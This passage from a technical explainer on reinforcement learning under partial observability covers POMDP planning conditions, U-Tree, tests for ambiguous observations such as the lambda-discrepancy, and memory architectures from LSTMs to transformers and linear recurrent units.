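Under this condition, an agent that starts with the wrong belief and updates it correctly soon gets close to the right one. The expected difference after $t$ steps is at most $(1-c^4)^t$ times the number of states. The agent can therefore plan with a short window of recent observations and actions. Golowich and colleagues' algorithm runs in quasipolynomial time, in which the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm exists under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic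 puzzles are. The guarantee is little help in choosing a practical window length, because with 100 states and $c=\tfrac12$, the bound does not fall below 0.1 until step 108.

For an agent with a narrow view, the condition is too strong. If two states always give the same observation, an agent certain of one expects the same observations as an agent certain of the other, so $c$ must be 0. Exact perceptual aliasing therefore rules out observability. Requiring only that each pair of states look different would not be enough. Suppose three places trigger a door sensor 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time. Any two differ clearly, but an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be in the first or the third expects the same readings as one that is certain it is in the second. Golowich and colleagues show that planning can still take exponential time in such worlds.

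Learning without a known model is hard for a different reason. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) describe a hidden combination lock in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*. The world starts in a good state and stays there only if the agent takes one particular action at each step. Any mistake leads to a bad state for the rest of the episode. Both states look the same until the last step, when the good one gives a reward of 1. With four actions and 20 steps, the agent has to choose 19 actions correctly, which leaves about 275 billion possible sequences. Each failed attempt rules out only one of them, whereas an agent that knew the model could open the lock on its first attempt.

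Liu and colleagues' weakly revealing condition excludes such locks. In its general form, it requires any two different beliefs to lead to measurably different observations over the next $m$ steps, for some choice of actions. The five-cell corridor meets this condition with $m=3$. Two readings are not enough to tell cell 1 from cell 4. Both have a door, and from either one, a move right leads to a cell without a door and a move left gives a door reading (in cell 1, the agent bumps into the wall and stays). After two moves right, though, an agent that started in cell 1 is at a door and one that started in cell 4 is not. The corridor that looks the same after a half-turn does not meet the condition for any $m$ when the agent's view turns with it.

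Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and follows the policy with the highest predicted return under any of them. Either the policy does well or the new data rule out the model that overestimated its return. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in the number of states, observations and steps, but exponential in $m$, and they prove that this exponential dependence is unavoidable in general. The guarantee is therefore weak for a task such as the corridor with a sign, where the two cases produce the same observations until the agent has walked to the junction and turned. The algorithm also has to search through all the possible models, which takes exponential computing time. For observable POMDPs, *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives a method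 that learns and plans in quasipolynomial time instead.

Other researchers allow exact aliasing most of the time, provided the agent occasionally learns exactly where it is. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives exact algorithms for deciding whether an agent in such a world can achieve a goal with probability 1. The algorithms only need to track the set of possible states, and there are finitely many such sets. Asadi and colleagues considered worlds in which every move has some chance of revealing the new state, as when a robot's sensor reports either its exact position or nothing. In these worlds, an algorithm can approximate the best long-run average reward, which is impossible for partially observable worlds in general. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm needs more than polynomial time in the worst case.

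*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives a useful condition for look-alike places. It calls a POMDP $\rho$-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the current observation alone is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state is. If each observation can come from at most $m$ states, guessing among them at random gives $\rho = 1/m$. In the five-cell corridor, the agent can guess at random among the three door cells after a door reading and between the other two cells otherwise, and be right with probability at least 0.3. The corridor without a compass is ½-decodable when the agent can see ten cells each way, because each view then comes from two states, although the agent may never find out which one it is in.

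Their algorithm plans in quasipolynomial time for any fixed $\rho$. The proof treats each guess as having an independent $\rho/2$ chance of being a revelation, meaning a guess that is certain to be right. With $\rho=\tfrac12$, the chance of 20 steps without a revelation is about 0.3 per cent. The agent cannot tell which guesses were revelations, but if it knew when the last one occurred, it could work out its exact belief from the observations and actions since then. So it remembers the recent steps and a probability for each possible time of the last revelation. Golowich and colleagues' proof requires the agent's belief to forget its starting point, but this one does not, because the summary can preserve information from the distant past. Decodability is also a weaker condition than observability. An algorithm can compute the best $\rho$ in polynomial time.

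The result covers planning only, and the combination lock shows why it cannot extend to learning. At each step the lock has two hidden states, good and bad, so a random guess is right half the time and the lock is ½-decodable. An agent that has the model can easily plan for the lock, but one that has to learn the model still has to search through the 275 billion sequences.

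## How can an agent find out that its observations are ambiguous?

An agent cannot tell from a single observation whether that observation is ambiguous. The robot facing the bare wall gets the same image wherever the charger is, and it has no list of true states to compare the image with, only its own record of observations, actions and rewards. If two states look the same but lead to different futures, the record will contain differences in later observations or rewards that the current observation doesn't explain.

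An agent that always remembers its last few observations can skip testing for ambiguity, but McCallum points out that a fixed window is rarely the right length. If the window is longer than the task needs, the number of internal states grows exponentially, and if it is too short, the ambiguity remains. Most tasks also need more memory at some steps than at others.

### Splitting a state when history changes the reward

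In Whitehead and Ballard's chain, an agent that always goes right sees the ambiguous observation $x$ twice per trip, just after $s_1$ and just after $s_4$. Its return from $x$ is 2048 in the first case and 4000 in the second. Using the previous observation to distinguish the two cases therefore helps the agent predict reward, so it should treat $x$ as two internal states. McCallum calls such a distinction a utile distinction.

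The agent needs this distinction to avoid the false peak, even though going right is best in both cases. McCallum's *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State* makes the same point with a maze.

McCallum's Utile Distinction Memory keeps statistics on the return from each internal state, grouped by the state the agent came from. It computes a confidence interval for the return of each action in each group, and splits the state if the intervals for the same action don't overlap between some groups. The old statistics combine experiences that now belong to different states, so the agent has to gather new ones after every split.

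McCallum's second algorithm, Nearest Sequence Memory, avoids this by storing every experience unsorted. To choose an action, the agent finds the past moments whose preceding experiences match its recent ones for the most steps, and averages their values. On two mazes it needed about a twentieth of the steps that Utile Distinction Memory did, and it learned two others that Utile Distinction Memory had not solved. On Chrisman's shuttle task it learned a good policy in under 1,000 steps, against almost 8,000 for Chrisman's own method. Its policies were not always optimal, which McCallum attributes mainly to the algorithm being unable to separate noise from real differences.

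### How U-Tree works

In 1996, McCallum, in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, combined the stored experiences with a statistical test in an algorithm called U-Tree. After each step, the agent adds an instance to the end of a chain:

$$T_t = \langle T_{t-1},\, a_{t-1},\, o_t,\, r_t \rangle$$

Each instance records the action taken, the resulting observation, the reward and a link to the previous instance. The observation is a list of features, such as readings from different sensors.

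A tree sorts these instances into internal states. Each branching point splits them by one feature at one moment. A history index gives that moment as a number of steps back, so 0 means now and 1 means one step ago. Past actions count as features too. To find its current internal state, the agent starts at the root and follows the branches that match its experience to a leaf. Each leaf is one internal state and stores a Q-value for every action.

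McCallum's example is a robot with a range sensor on each side and a bump sensor. On one path through its tree, the agent checks the current left reading, then its last action, then the right reading from one step earlier. On another path, it needs only the current left reading. The agent therefore uses a longer memory only where it has found one useful.

At the start of learning the tree has only a root, so the agent treats every situation as the same state. After each step it updates its values using the stored instances as a model of the world:

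$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are leaves. $R(s,a)$ is the average reward over the instances in which the agent took action $a$ in leaf $s$, and $\Pr(s' \mid s,a)$ is the fraction of those instances that led to leaf $s'$.

To look for new distinctions, the agent grows temporary branches, called the fringe, below the leaves. Each set of fringe branches represents a hypothesis, such as that the left sensor's reading two steps ago matters in this state. The agent sorts the leaf's instances into the fringe branches and compares the future discounted rewards in each. If the rewards differ significantly, the agent turns the fringe branches into permanent leaves and can test further distinctions below them. The new leaves already contain the relevant past instances, so the agent doesn't have to gather the data again.

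The comparison uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let $F_1(v)$ and $F_2(v)$ be the fractions of instances in two branches whose return is at most $v$. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_v\,|F_1(v) - F_2(v)|$$

If the two sets of returns don't overlap, $D$ is 1, as it is for $x$ in the chain, where every return after $s_4$ is higher than every return after $s_1$. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the agent then needs four visits of each kind to justify a split. If $D$ is 0.2, it needs more than 90 of each. The test compares whole distributions, so it can also split a state when two branches have the same average return but one varies more. Such a split may not help the agent choose an action.

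### Learning to drive in traffic

McCallum tested U-Tree on a simulated four-lane highway with trucks that move faster or slower than the agent. The agent steers but cannot control its speed. It can look at only one lane at a time and has five actions: look ahead in the lane to its left, in its own lane or in the lane to its right, look backwards, or move into the lane it is looking at. Its reward is −10 for scraping past a slower truck, −1 while a fast truck behind it is honking, and 0.1 otherwise.

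The agent hears whether a truck is honking. It also senses which side and direction it is looking, whether it sees a truck, the road or the shoulder, what colour that is, how far away it is (with an optional finer reading) and whether it is getting closer. These values combine into 2,592 sensor states, while the simulated world has over 21,000 states. Many sensor states are ambiguous because a view of one lane doesn't show whether a truck is coming up in another. In some situations the agent needs a memory of length three, and a fixed window of that length would give about 16 billion internal states.

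U-Tree's solution had 143 states, and the agent performed better with them than with a policy that an expert had written by hand in two hours. Because it had fewer internal states than observations, the agent had to merge many observations whose differences didn't matter, while still using memory to separate some that looked the same. *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State* describes U-Tree's predecessor, Utile Suffix Memory, which could not have done this efficiently. It treats each observation as an indivisible symbol, so each branching point would have needed thousands of branches.

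The search for distinctions still takes a lot of computation. Eight readings over three steps give 24 candidate distinctions for each leaf and 276 pairs, before counting past actions. If none of the 24 mattered, a 5 per cent test would still accept about one by chance on average. McCallum reduces the work by dropping fringe branches that contain no instances and by fixing the order in which features may appear, although a fixed order can rule out some useful splits. *Multi-Modal Utile Distinctions* (Dabney and McGovern, 2010) keeps the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test but lets the agent restructure its tree during learning so that it stays compact.

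### Testing whether history predicts observations

Chrisman's 1992 system splits states when this helps to predict what the agent will perceive, whether or not it affects reward. Suppose the driving agent looks away from a red truck and then looks back. Remembering the colour helps it predict the next reading, so a system like Chrisman's would use an internal state to store it. U-Tree would have no need to, because the colour doesn't affect reward.

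When rewards are rare, observations can reveal ambiguity sooner than returns. Until an agent in the chain first reaches the goal, all its returns are 0, so U-Tree has no evidence for splitting $x$. But the agent can already learn that going right from $x$ leads to $s_3$ if it came from $s_1$ and to $s_6$ if it came from $s_4$.

*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) turns this idea into a score between 0 and 1. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two linear models then predict the forest's errors, one from the current step alone and the other from the current step and the two before it. The score is the proportion by which the two earlier steps reduce the remaining error, or 0 if they don't reduce it.

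Mysore trained agents on six simulated control tasks with up to three algorithms each, for 16 combinations. He then added noise to their recorded observations and made it increasingly persistent from one step to the next. Earlier observations matter more when the noise is more persistent, so the score should have risen. It rose in 7 combinations but fell in 8, mostly on tasks with few sensor readings. Mysore attributes this to the forest learning the noise pattern itself in these tasks, which left nothing for the linear models to detect.

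In a separate test, he hid the velocities in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The score was 0.42 on data from a trained agent but 0.002 on data from an agent acting at random, although the same information was missing from both. The higher score was right to trust, since a memoryless agent earned 43 points out of 500, while one that also received the two previous observations earned all 500. A score near zero is weaker evidence because it can mean that the observations are sufficient, that the forest absorbed the signal, or that the agent's behaviour did not expose the problem.

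### Comparing two value estimates

Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, proposed a test that does not require the agent to search its history. If observations have the Markov property, one-step bootstrapping and Monte Carlo learning converge to the same values for a fixed policy. If they differ, the observations must be ambiguous. The λ-discrepancy is the size of the difference between the Q-functions that an agent learns with two settings of λ:

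$$\Lambda_\pi^{\lambda_1,\lambda_2} = \lVert Q_\pi^{\lambda_1} - Q_\pi^{\lambda_2} \rVert = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(Q_\pi^{\lambda_1}(o,a) - Q_\pi^{\lambda_2}(o,a))^2\big]}$$

The second form averages over the observations and actions that occur under policy $\pi$, so the agent can estimate it from its own experience. Allen and colleagues also allow other ways of weighting them.

In the chain, the two estimates for $x$ are 2688 and 3024, a gap of 336. The gap is larger at $s_3$ (840) and $s_4$ (1049), although the agent's sensors identify both states perfectly. Over the seven steps of a trip, from $s_0$ (where the gap is 410) to $s_6$ (where it is 0), the formula above gives an average of about 593. The measure therefore shows that some observation is ambiguous, but the gap need not be largest at that observation. If the agent remembers its previous observation, $x$ becomes two internal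 states, both methods give the true values, and the discrepancy drops to zero.

A positive discrepancy also doesn't mean that the ambiguity harms the policy. Confusing $s_5$ and $s_6$ instead does no harm, yet the estimates for their shared observation are about 4167 and 4500, a gap of 333, which is almost the same as for $x$.

### What the theorem guarantees

Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero for every policy if each observation comes from only one state. Their main theorem is that if the discrepancy is nonzero for at least one policy, it is nonzero for all policies except a set of measure zero, so an agent that chose its action probabilities at random would almost never pick one of the exceptions. The proof uses the fact that the discrepancy is the size of an analytic function of those probabilities, meaning a function that can be written as a power series near every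 point, and such a function is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere.

Their T-maze, a version of the corridor with a sign, shows an exception. The first square is blue or red, which tells the agent whether to go up or down at the junction. The correct turn gives a reward of 4 and the wrong one −0.1. Suppose the agent walks straight to the junction and goes up with probability $p$ whatever the colour was. Without discounting, the average return after blue is $4.1p - 0.1$. One-step bootstrapping gives 1.95 after either colour, because both lead to the same corridor observation. The two estimates differ by $4.1\,|p-\tfrac12|$, so an agent that always goes up gets 4 and 1.95 after blue. The agent can detect the ambiguity for any $p$ except $\tfrac12$, where both methods give 1.95.

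In some tasks the discrepancy is zero for every policy even though different states look alike. This is sometimes correct. If the agent always reaches the look-alike states in the same fixed proportion, its history doesn't help it tell them apart, and Allen and colleagues show that the task is equivalent to an MDP.

In their Parity Check task, a zero is misleading. The agent sees two colours in turn, red or blue and then pink or cyan, and must go up at a junction if they match (red with pink, or blue with cyan) and down if they don't. The agent needs memory, but gains and losses cancel, so every observation has an expected return of zero under both methods. A U-Tree agent with a fringe only one level deep would also miss the need for memory, because going up is right half the time given either colour alone, and only the two colours together predict reward.

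Such tasks seem to be rare. Allen and colleagues found that changing the starting probabilities of Parity Check or letting the agent stay in place at one colour produced a discrepancy for almost all policies. Giving the agent one bit of memory with random rules for updating it also nearly always produced a discrepancy.

### Turning the measure into a training signal

A discrepancy shows that the agent needs memory, but not what it should remember. Allen and colleagues therefore adjust a memory function, which computes the next memory state from the current observation, action and memory state, to reduce the discrepancy. On small POMDPs with known models, including the tiger problem and Chrisman's shuttle task, they generated 100 random policies, kept the one with the largest discrepancy, and changed the memory function step by step to reduce it. They then trained a policy with this memory,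 and it got more reward than a policy without it. On Parity Check, the method succeeded starting from a random memory, while learning without memory did no better than acting at random.

For larger tasks they used PPO with a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal state $z_t$ at every step and so can act as a memory. Two value estimates, $V_1$ and $V_2$, read the same internal state and learn with different settings of λ. Training minimizes

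$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(V_1(z_t)-V_2(z_t))^2\big] + (1-\beta)\,(L_1 + L_2)$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the usual errors of the two estimates and $\beta$ sets the weight on agreement. The usual errors prevent the estimates from agreeing on arbitrary numbers. The network can do well on both parts by storing what makes the two targets agree. The second estimate adds about 12 per cent to the number of parameters, and training takes about as long as before.

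They ran this agent 30 times on each of four tasks: a one-player version of Battleship in which the agent learns only whether its last shot hit, Pac-Man with short-range sensors, and RockSample on grids of 11 by 11 and 15 by 15. On all four, it learned faster and scored significantly higher than the same recurrent agent without the extra loss. On the larger RockSample, the agents without the loss learned to leave immediately for a reward of 10 and never improved, while the agent with the loss also learned to collect rocks. The extra loss did not help on the small POMDPs because the ordinary recurrent agent was already close to optimal.

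The new agent had more settings to tune, with up to 400 combinations compared with 20 for the ordinary one. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the search included versions with two value estimates and no agreement loss, and none of these came out best. The theorem doesn't fully explain the gain either, because it concerns values after learning has converged, while the loss compares estimates that are still changing. Allen and colleagues leave open why the loss works so well in practice. Tao and colleagues later included the agent in their 2025 benchmark as one of three methods with memory.

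### How much data the tests need

An agent that estimates the λ-discrepancy has to tell a real gap from random variation in its returns. If it goes up two-thirds of the time in the T-maze, the gap after blue is about 0.68, but individual returns are either 4 or −0.1. To reduce the standard error of the average return to a third of the gap, the agent needs 72 trips that start with blue, even if its bootstrapped estimate is already exact. If it goes up 55 per cent of the time, it needs about 890. The gap is therefore hardest to detect early in learning, when the agent's choices are still close to random.

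U-Tree can find the same ambiguity with much less data, because it compares the returns of one action at the junction itself. Going up always gives a return of 4 after blue and −0.1 after red, so four upward turns after each colour are enough, however often the agent chooses to go up. But the agent must already be testing the right distinction, which here is the colour six steps earlier. A fringe that reaches only three steps back will never include it. A longer fringe won't help much if the agent sometimes bumps into a wall, because the colour may then be six steps back on one trip and eight on the next.

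## How do neural networks learn to remember what has left the view?

U-Tree searches its records for past observations worth remembering. Neural networks instead take in a stretch of the past, or a compressed summary of it, and training gradually adjusts how they use it.

### Stacking recent frames

The simplest way to give a network information about the past is to feed it the last few observations together. DQN, the deep version of Q-learning that learned to play Atari games from the screen, takes the last four frames as input. In Pong, these are enough to show the ball's velocity. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, considered 49 Atari games and could not identify any that was still partially observable with four frames.

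Stacking does not help with anything older than the oldest frame. *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) uses a T-maze in which the agent sees three digits. At the start they are 110 or 011, depending on whether the goal is north or south of the junction. Every corridor square then shows 101, and the junction shows 010. The agent receives 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one, as in Allen and colleagues' later version. If the junction is $N$ steps from the start, a stack of four frames still includes the sign only when $N$ is 3 or less. Bakker's longest corridor had $N=70$, so an agent would need 71 frames, plus one for every wasted step. Longer stacks also take longer to train on. Hausknecht and Stone measured about 9 milliseconds for a backward training pass with one frame and 27 with ten.

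### Memory that the agent writes with its own actions

An agent can remember a fact for longer than any fixed window of observations if it can store the fact in external memory. In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave an agent a few bits that it could set and clear by its own actions and see in its next observation. In their example, a cart drives back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point but cannot see whether it is loaded. One bit is enough to solve this problem. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while it is set, then clears it at the loading point and drives left.

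The designer can add a separate writing action for each memory bit or combine every movement with every possible setting of the bits. With four movements and three bits, the first method gives seven actions but uses a time step for each write, while the second avoids that delay but gives 32 actions. Peshkin and colleagues usually prefer the smaller set, and suggest not discounting the steps spent on writing.

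The agent is still memoryless in that it reacts only to what it currently sees, which now includes its own notes, so algorithms such as Sarsa with a high λ still apply. Learning to use the notes is hard at first because it can require two new behaviors at once. In the T-maze, the agent must both store the sign in a bit and use that bit at the junction, so changing only one of these behaviors at a time brings no improvement.

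### How a recurrent network remembers

A recurrent network replaces the bits with a list of numbers, and the writing actions with a trained memory function:

$$m_t = f(o_t, a_t, m_{t-1})$$

The agent chooses $a_t$ from the observation $o_t$ and the memory $m_{t-1}$, then updates the memory. Many networks instead take in the new observation before choosing, so the action they receive is the previous one, $a_{t-1}$. Some networks receive no actions, but in a corridor where all the squares look the same, an agent needs its own actions to count how far it has walked. In *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017) feed their network pairs of actions and observations.

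Unlike a bit, $m_t$ can change by small amounts, so training can calculate how a slightly different memory at the sign would have changed the error at the junction. This calculation, backpropagation through time, works backwards through the steps and multiplies one factor for each:

$$\frac{\partial m_t}{\partial m_{t-k}} = \prod_{j=t-k+1}^{t} \frac{\partial m_j}{\partial m_{j-1}}$$

A signal multiplied by about 0.9 at each step shrinks to half a per cent of its original size after 50 steps, while one multiplied by about 1.1 grows 117-fold. So a simple recurrent network tends to learn either nothing about distant events or something unstable.

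Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) reduces the problem by keeping information in cells that change only when gates allow it. Leaving out some details, a cell follows

$$c_t = k_t\,c_{t-1} + w_t\,g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the candidate content, and the network computes the forget gate $k_t$ and the input gate $w_t$, both between 0 and 1, from its current input and memory. In the T-maze, the cell could store +1 or −1 at the sign by opening the input gate, then keep $k_t$ near 1 and $w_t$ near 0 along the corridor. With $k_t=0.99$, 61 per cent of the stored value remains after 50 steps, and the training signal passed back through the cell shrinks by the same factor. A third gate controls when the rest of the network can read the cell. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a later design, uses one gate to set how much of the old memory the new content replaces.

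Bakker ran his LSTM agent ten times at each corridor length. It learned the task in every run up to $N=50$ and in fewer runs beyond that. A simple recurrent network coped only with shorter corridors, and a table-based agent with one memory bit did worst. Bakker attributes the table-based agent's result to its not calculating how its earlier choices affected its present performance. In a second version, randomizing the first and third digits in the corridor hardly affected either network.

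Learning also depended on how the agent explored. Early in training the agent wanders, so the delay between sign and junction is long and varies from trip to trip, and the agent has to learn to walk straight before it can learn to remember the sign. Bakker therefore trained a second network to predict where value errors would be large, and had the agent explore more in those places, mostly at the junction.

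A pole-balancing task required the agent to remember information indefinitely. The agent could see which of two modes it was in only during the first 50 steps, and the two push actions swapped directions between modes. The simple recurrent network never learned to balance the pole for longer than those 50 steps. The LSTM agent learned to balance it indefinitely in both modes in two of ten runs, and for hundreds or thousands of steps in the other eight.

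### Blank screens and short training windows

Hausknecht and Stone put an LSTM layer into DQN to make DRQN, which receives one frame at a time. To make Pong partially observable even to an agent given several frames, they blanked each screen with probability one half. An agent needs at least two visible frames to work out the ball's velocity. A stack of four frames has fewer than two visible 31 per cent of the time, and a stack of ten about 1 per cent. On this flickering Pong, DRQN scored 12.1 and DQN −9.9.

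Hausknecht and Stone found that their recurrent network, DRQN, had no systematic advantage over DQN across ten flickering games. It did better on Pong, but on Beam Rider it scored 618 against DQN's 1,686. However, when they trained both networks on normal games and then blanked some of the screens, DRQN kept more of its score at every level of blanking.

They trained DRQN on ten-step sequences starting at random points in stored episodes, and reset its memory to zeros at the start of each sequence. Such truncated training is faster, since 30 steps took more than twice as long as ten, but it limits what the network can learn to remember. In a T-maze with $N=20$, no ten-step sequence contains both the sign and the junction, so whenever the network trains on the junction, its memory holds nothing about the sign. It can only learn the average reward for each turn, which is 1.95 if both goals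 are equally likely.

Carrying the memory forward from the start of the episode helps only in part. The network can then learn to use any trace of the sign that happens to survive until the junction, but it doesn't learn to preserve that trace because the training signal still stops ten steps back. Training on shorter corridors may help, because LSTMs can sometimes apply what they learned on short sequences to longer ones.

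### Stale memories in replayed experience

DQN stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples of it. The agent doesn't consult this buffer when it acts, and *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reserves the word "memory" for the recurrent state to distinguish the two. Training a recurrent network on replayed sequences requires choosing a recurrent state for the start of each sequence. If that state is all zeros, the network trains from a situation that seldom occurs during play. The learner can instead save the state along with the experience, but the network's weights have changed since then, so the saved values may no longer represent the same information.

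In 2019, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this staleness in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* and built R2D2, an agent that reduces it. R2D2 starts each replayed sequence from the saved memory, then runs the current network through the first part of the sequence without training on it. This step, known as burn-in, lets the memory adjust to the new weights. With the same design choices for every game, R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on a suite of 57 Atari games.

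Each fix compensates for a weakness in the other. Suppose the sign in a T-maze appeared 100 steps before the replayed sequence begins. Burn-in alone cannot recover it because it is not in the sequence. The saved memory may contain it, but in a form that suited older weights. Neither fix carries the training signal back to the sign, so the limit from truncated training remains.

The drift can be severe over long histories. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), tiny changes in a network's weights can make its summary of a history diverge exponentially with the history's length. The paper's agents have to remember events from episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and their memory has a much smaller learning rate than the rest of the network.

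### Attention over stored steps

A recurrent network has to process steps in order and fit everything into a memory of fixed size, two limits that *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) singles out. A transformer keeps a record of each past step, up to some maximum, and chooses among them when it needs one. It computes a query $q$ from the current step and compares it with a key $k_i$ for each stored step. Apart from a scaling constant, the weight on step $i$ is

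$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j}}$$

The network then averages the stored contents using these weights. This is attention over memory, and it does not move any sensor. At the T-maze junction, the sign gets 90 per cent of the weight if its score $q\cdot k_i$ is higher than that of the corridor squares by about 6 in a corridor of 50 squares, or about 9.5 in one of 1,500. The training signal also reaches the sign directly, however long ago the agent saw it.

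Early attempts to use transformers in reinforcement learning failed. In *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Parisotto, Song and colleagues trained a standard transformer on DMLab-30, a suite of 30 tasks. It scored 5.0, while an LSTM agent scored 99.3, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100.

They made two changes. In a standard transformer, a normalization step after every layer alters the signal on its way through. Moving this step onto a side branch lets the current observation pass straight through the untrained network, so the agent starts out nearly memoryless and can learn reactive behaviour first. This change alone raised the score to 107.0. They then put a gate between each layer's input $x$ and its newly computed output $\hat h$, which works like the gate in a GRU:

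$$(1-z)\,x + z\,\hat h$$

The gate starts mostly closed, with $z$ around 0.12, so the network at first passes most of its input through. The full design, the Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL), scored 117.6, and most of its gain over the LSTM came from levels that need memory.

GTrXL's size may explain part of the gain, since it had 66.4 million parameters and the LSTM had 9.25 million. A thinner version with 22.4 million still scored 111.5. The gate also made training more reliable. Parisotto and colleagues tried 25 settings on a memory task, and training diverged in 16 per cent of runs with the reordered transformer and in none with GTrXL.

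### Remembering and assigning credit

An agent that fails the T-maze may have forgotten the sign, or it may not have learned which of its earlier actions led to the reward. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, define a length for each of these two abilities. The memory length of a policy is the smallest number of recent steps that determines what it does. The credit-assignment length of a situation is the smallest number of future steps after which the best action $a^*$ has earned more than every worse action $a'$:

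$$c = \min\{\,n : G_n(a^*) > G_n(a') \ \text{for all worse } a'\,\}$$

Here $G_n$ is the expected reward over the next $n$ steps. The value for a whole task is the largest $c$ that the agent meets while following an optimal policy. If there are several optimal policies, it is the smallest of their largest values.

Many tasks that researchers use to test memory turn out to require little of it, or to require both abilities at once:

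| Task | Steps per episode | Memory length of the best policy | Credit-assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-maze | up to 1,500 | whole episode | 1 |
| Active T-maze | up to 500 | whole episode | whole episode |
| Bakker's T-maze | 70 | whole episode | whole episode |
| MiniGrid Memory, 17 by 17 | 1,445 | at most 51 | at most 51 |
| Simulated robots with hidden velocities | 1,000 | 2 | short |
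| Key-to-Door (pick up a key, open a door much later) | 530 | short | whole episode |

Ni and colleagues designed the first two tasks in the table to separate the abilities. In the Passive T-maze, the agent sees the sign at the start and receives a small penalty for each step on which it is behind schedule. It learns immediately that it should keep walking, so the only difficulty is remembering the sign. In the Active T-maze, the sign is one step to the left of the start. Stepping left to read it carries no penalty, but brings no reward until the final step, and then only if the agent uses the sign at the junction. The agent therefore has the same trouble getting started as it did with the memory bit, but now over the whole episode.

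In the Passive T-maze, a transformer agent succeeded at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. An LSTM agent began to fail at 250, where it did worse than a memoryless agent that guesses. In the Active T-maze, both failed at 250. Transformers did better than LSTMs at lengths of around 100, and adding layers helped at those lengths but not at 250. The transformer's memory was long enough, since it had solved the passive version at 1,500 steps, and it still reached the junction, so its failure points to credit assignment.

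The comparison used one kind of transformer, of modest size, with learning algorithms that bootstrap. A different algorithm might assign credit over longer periods with the same network. At long delays in an image-based version of the passive task, the transformer succeeded about as often as it would have by guessing, so even a long memory was hard to train when many small rewards surrounded the one that depended on it.

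*Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) varies the two difficulties separately in artificial tasks. When the next state depended on more past steps, agents learned more slowly, whatever kind of memory they had. When only the reward came later, the best policy still needed no memory, and agents with memory did no better than a plain network without it.

### Where transformers struggle

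Recalling one sign is different from combining many observations into a running estimate. Suppose an agent sometimes turns around in a symmetrical corridor, with no compass and a view that turns with it. Whether it faces the way it started depends on whether it has turned an even or odd number of times. A recurrent network can track this with one bit that it flips at every turn. A transformer has no running state, so it has to recompute the answer at every step from all the stored turns.

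Computer scientists call this problem PARITY. It is a regular language, meaning that a machine with finitely many states can recognize it. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) shows that every regular language can be turned into a POMDP in which the agent reads a sequence of symbols and then must accept or reject it. An agent that could solve all POMDPs could therefore recognize all regular languages.

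Lu and colleagues argue that transformers fail on long PARITY sequences because each stored step loses influence as the history grows. With fixed network weights, changing one of $n$ inputs changes the final output by at most a constant divided by $n$. Similarly, in the T-maze, a score advantage that gives the sign 90 per cent of the attention in a corridor of 50 squares gives it only 8 per cent in one of 5,000. But a single extra turn always reverses the correct answer to PARITY, so if similar outputs lead to similar action probabilities, the agent must fail on long enough sequences. The proof does not cover an agent that always takes the action with the highest value, because a tiny difference in value can change its choice. Other researchers have built a transformer by hand that recognizes PARITY in this way. For harder regular languages, Lu and colleagues also prove, under a standard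 assumption from complexity theory, that transformers of fixed depth would need impractically many parameters even for histories of limited length.

In one study, transformers solved a task much like the T-maze, which requires comparing only the first and last symbols. On PARITY, the LSTM tracked the true state better on longer sequences, while the transformer's internal states mostly reflected the current symbol.

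Lu and colleagues then compared three types of memory on eight simulated robot tasks that hide either positions or velocities. A linear recurrent unit (LRU) averaged 88.2, an LSTM 74.6 and a GPT-style transformer 39.3. The LRU beat the transformer on all eight tasks, and the LSTM beat it on five. When nothing was hidden, the three scored about the same.

Ni and colleagues estimate that an agent needs only its last two observations when the velocities are hidden, so the theory about long histories does not explain these scores well. Slow learning is a more likely cause, since transformers usually needed more experience than LSTMs to reach the same score in Ni and colleagues' runs on such tasks.

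### Linear recurrent memories

The LRU removes the gates and the nonlinear function from the recurrent step. Each unit of its memory follows

$$x_t = \lambda x_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_t = \sum_{k} \lambda^k u_{t-k}$$

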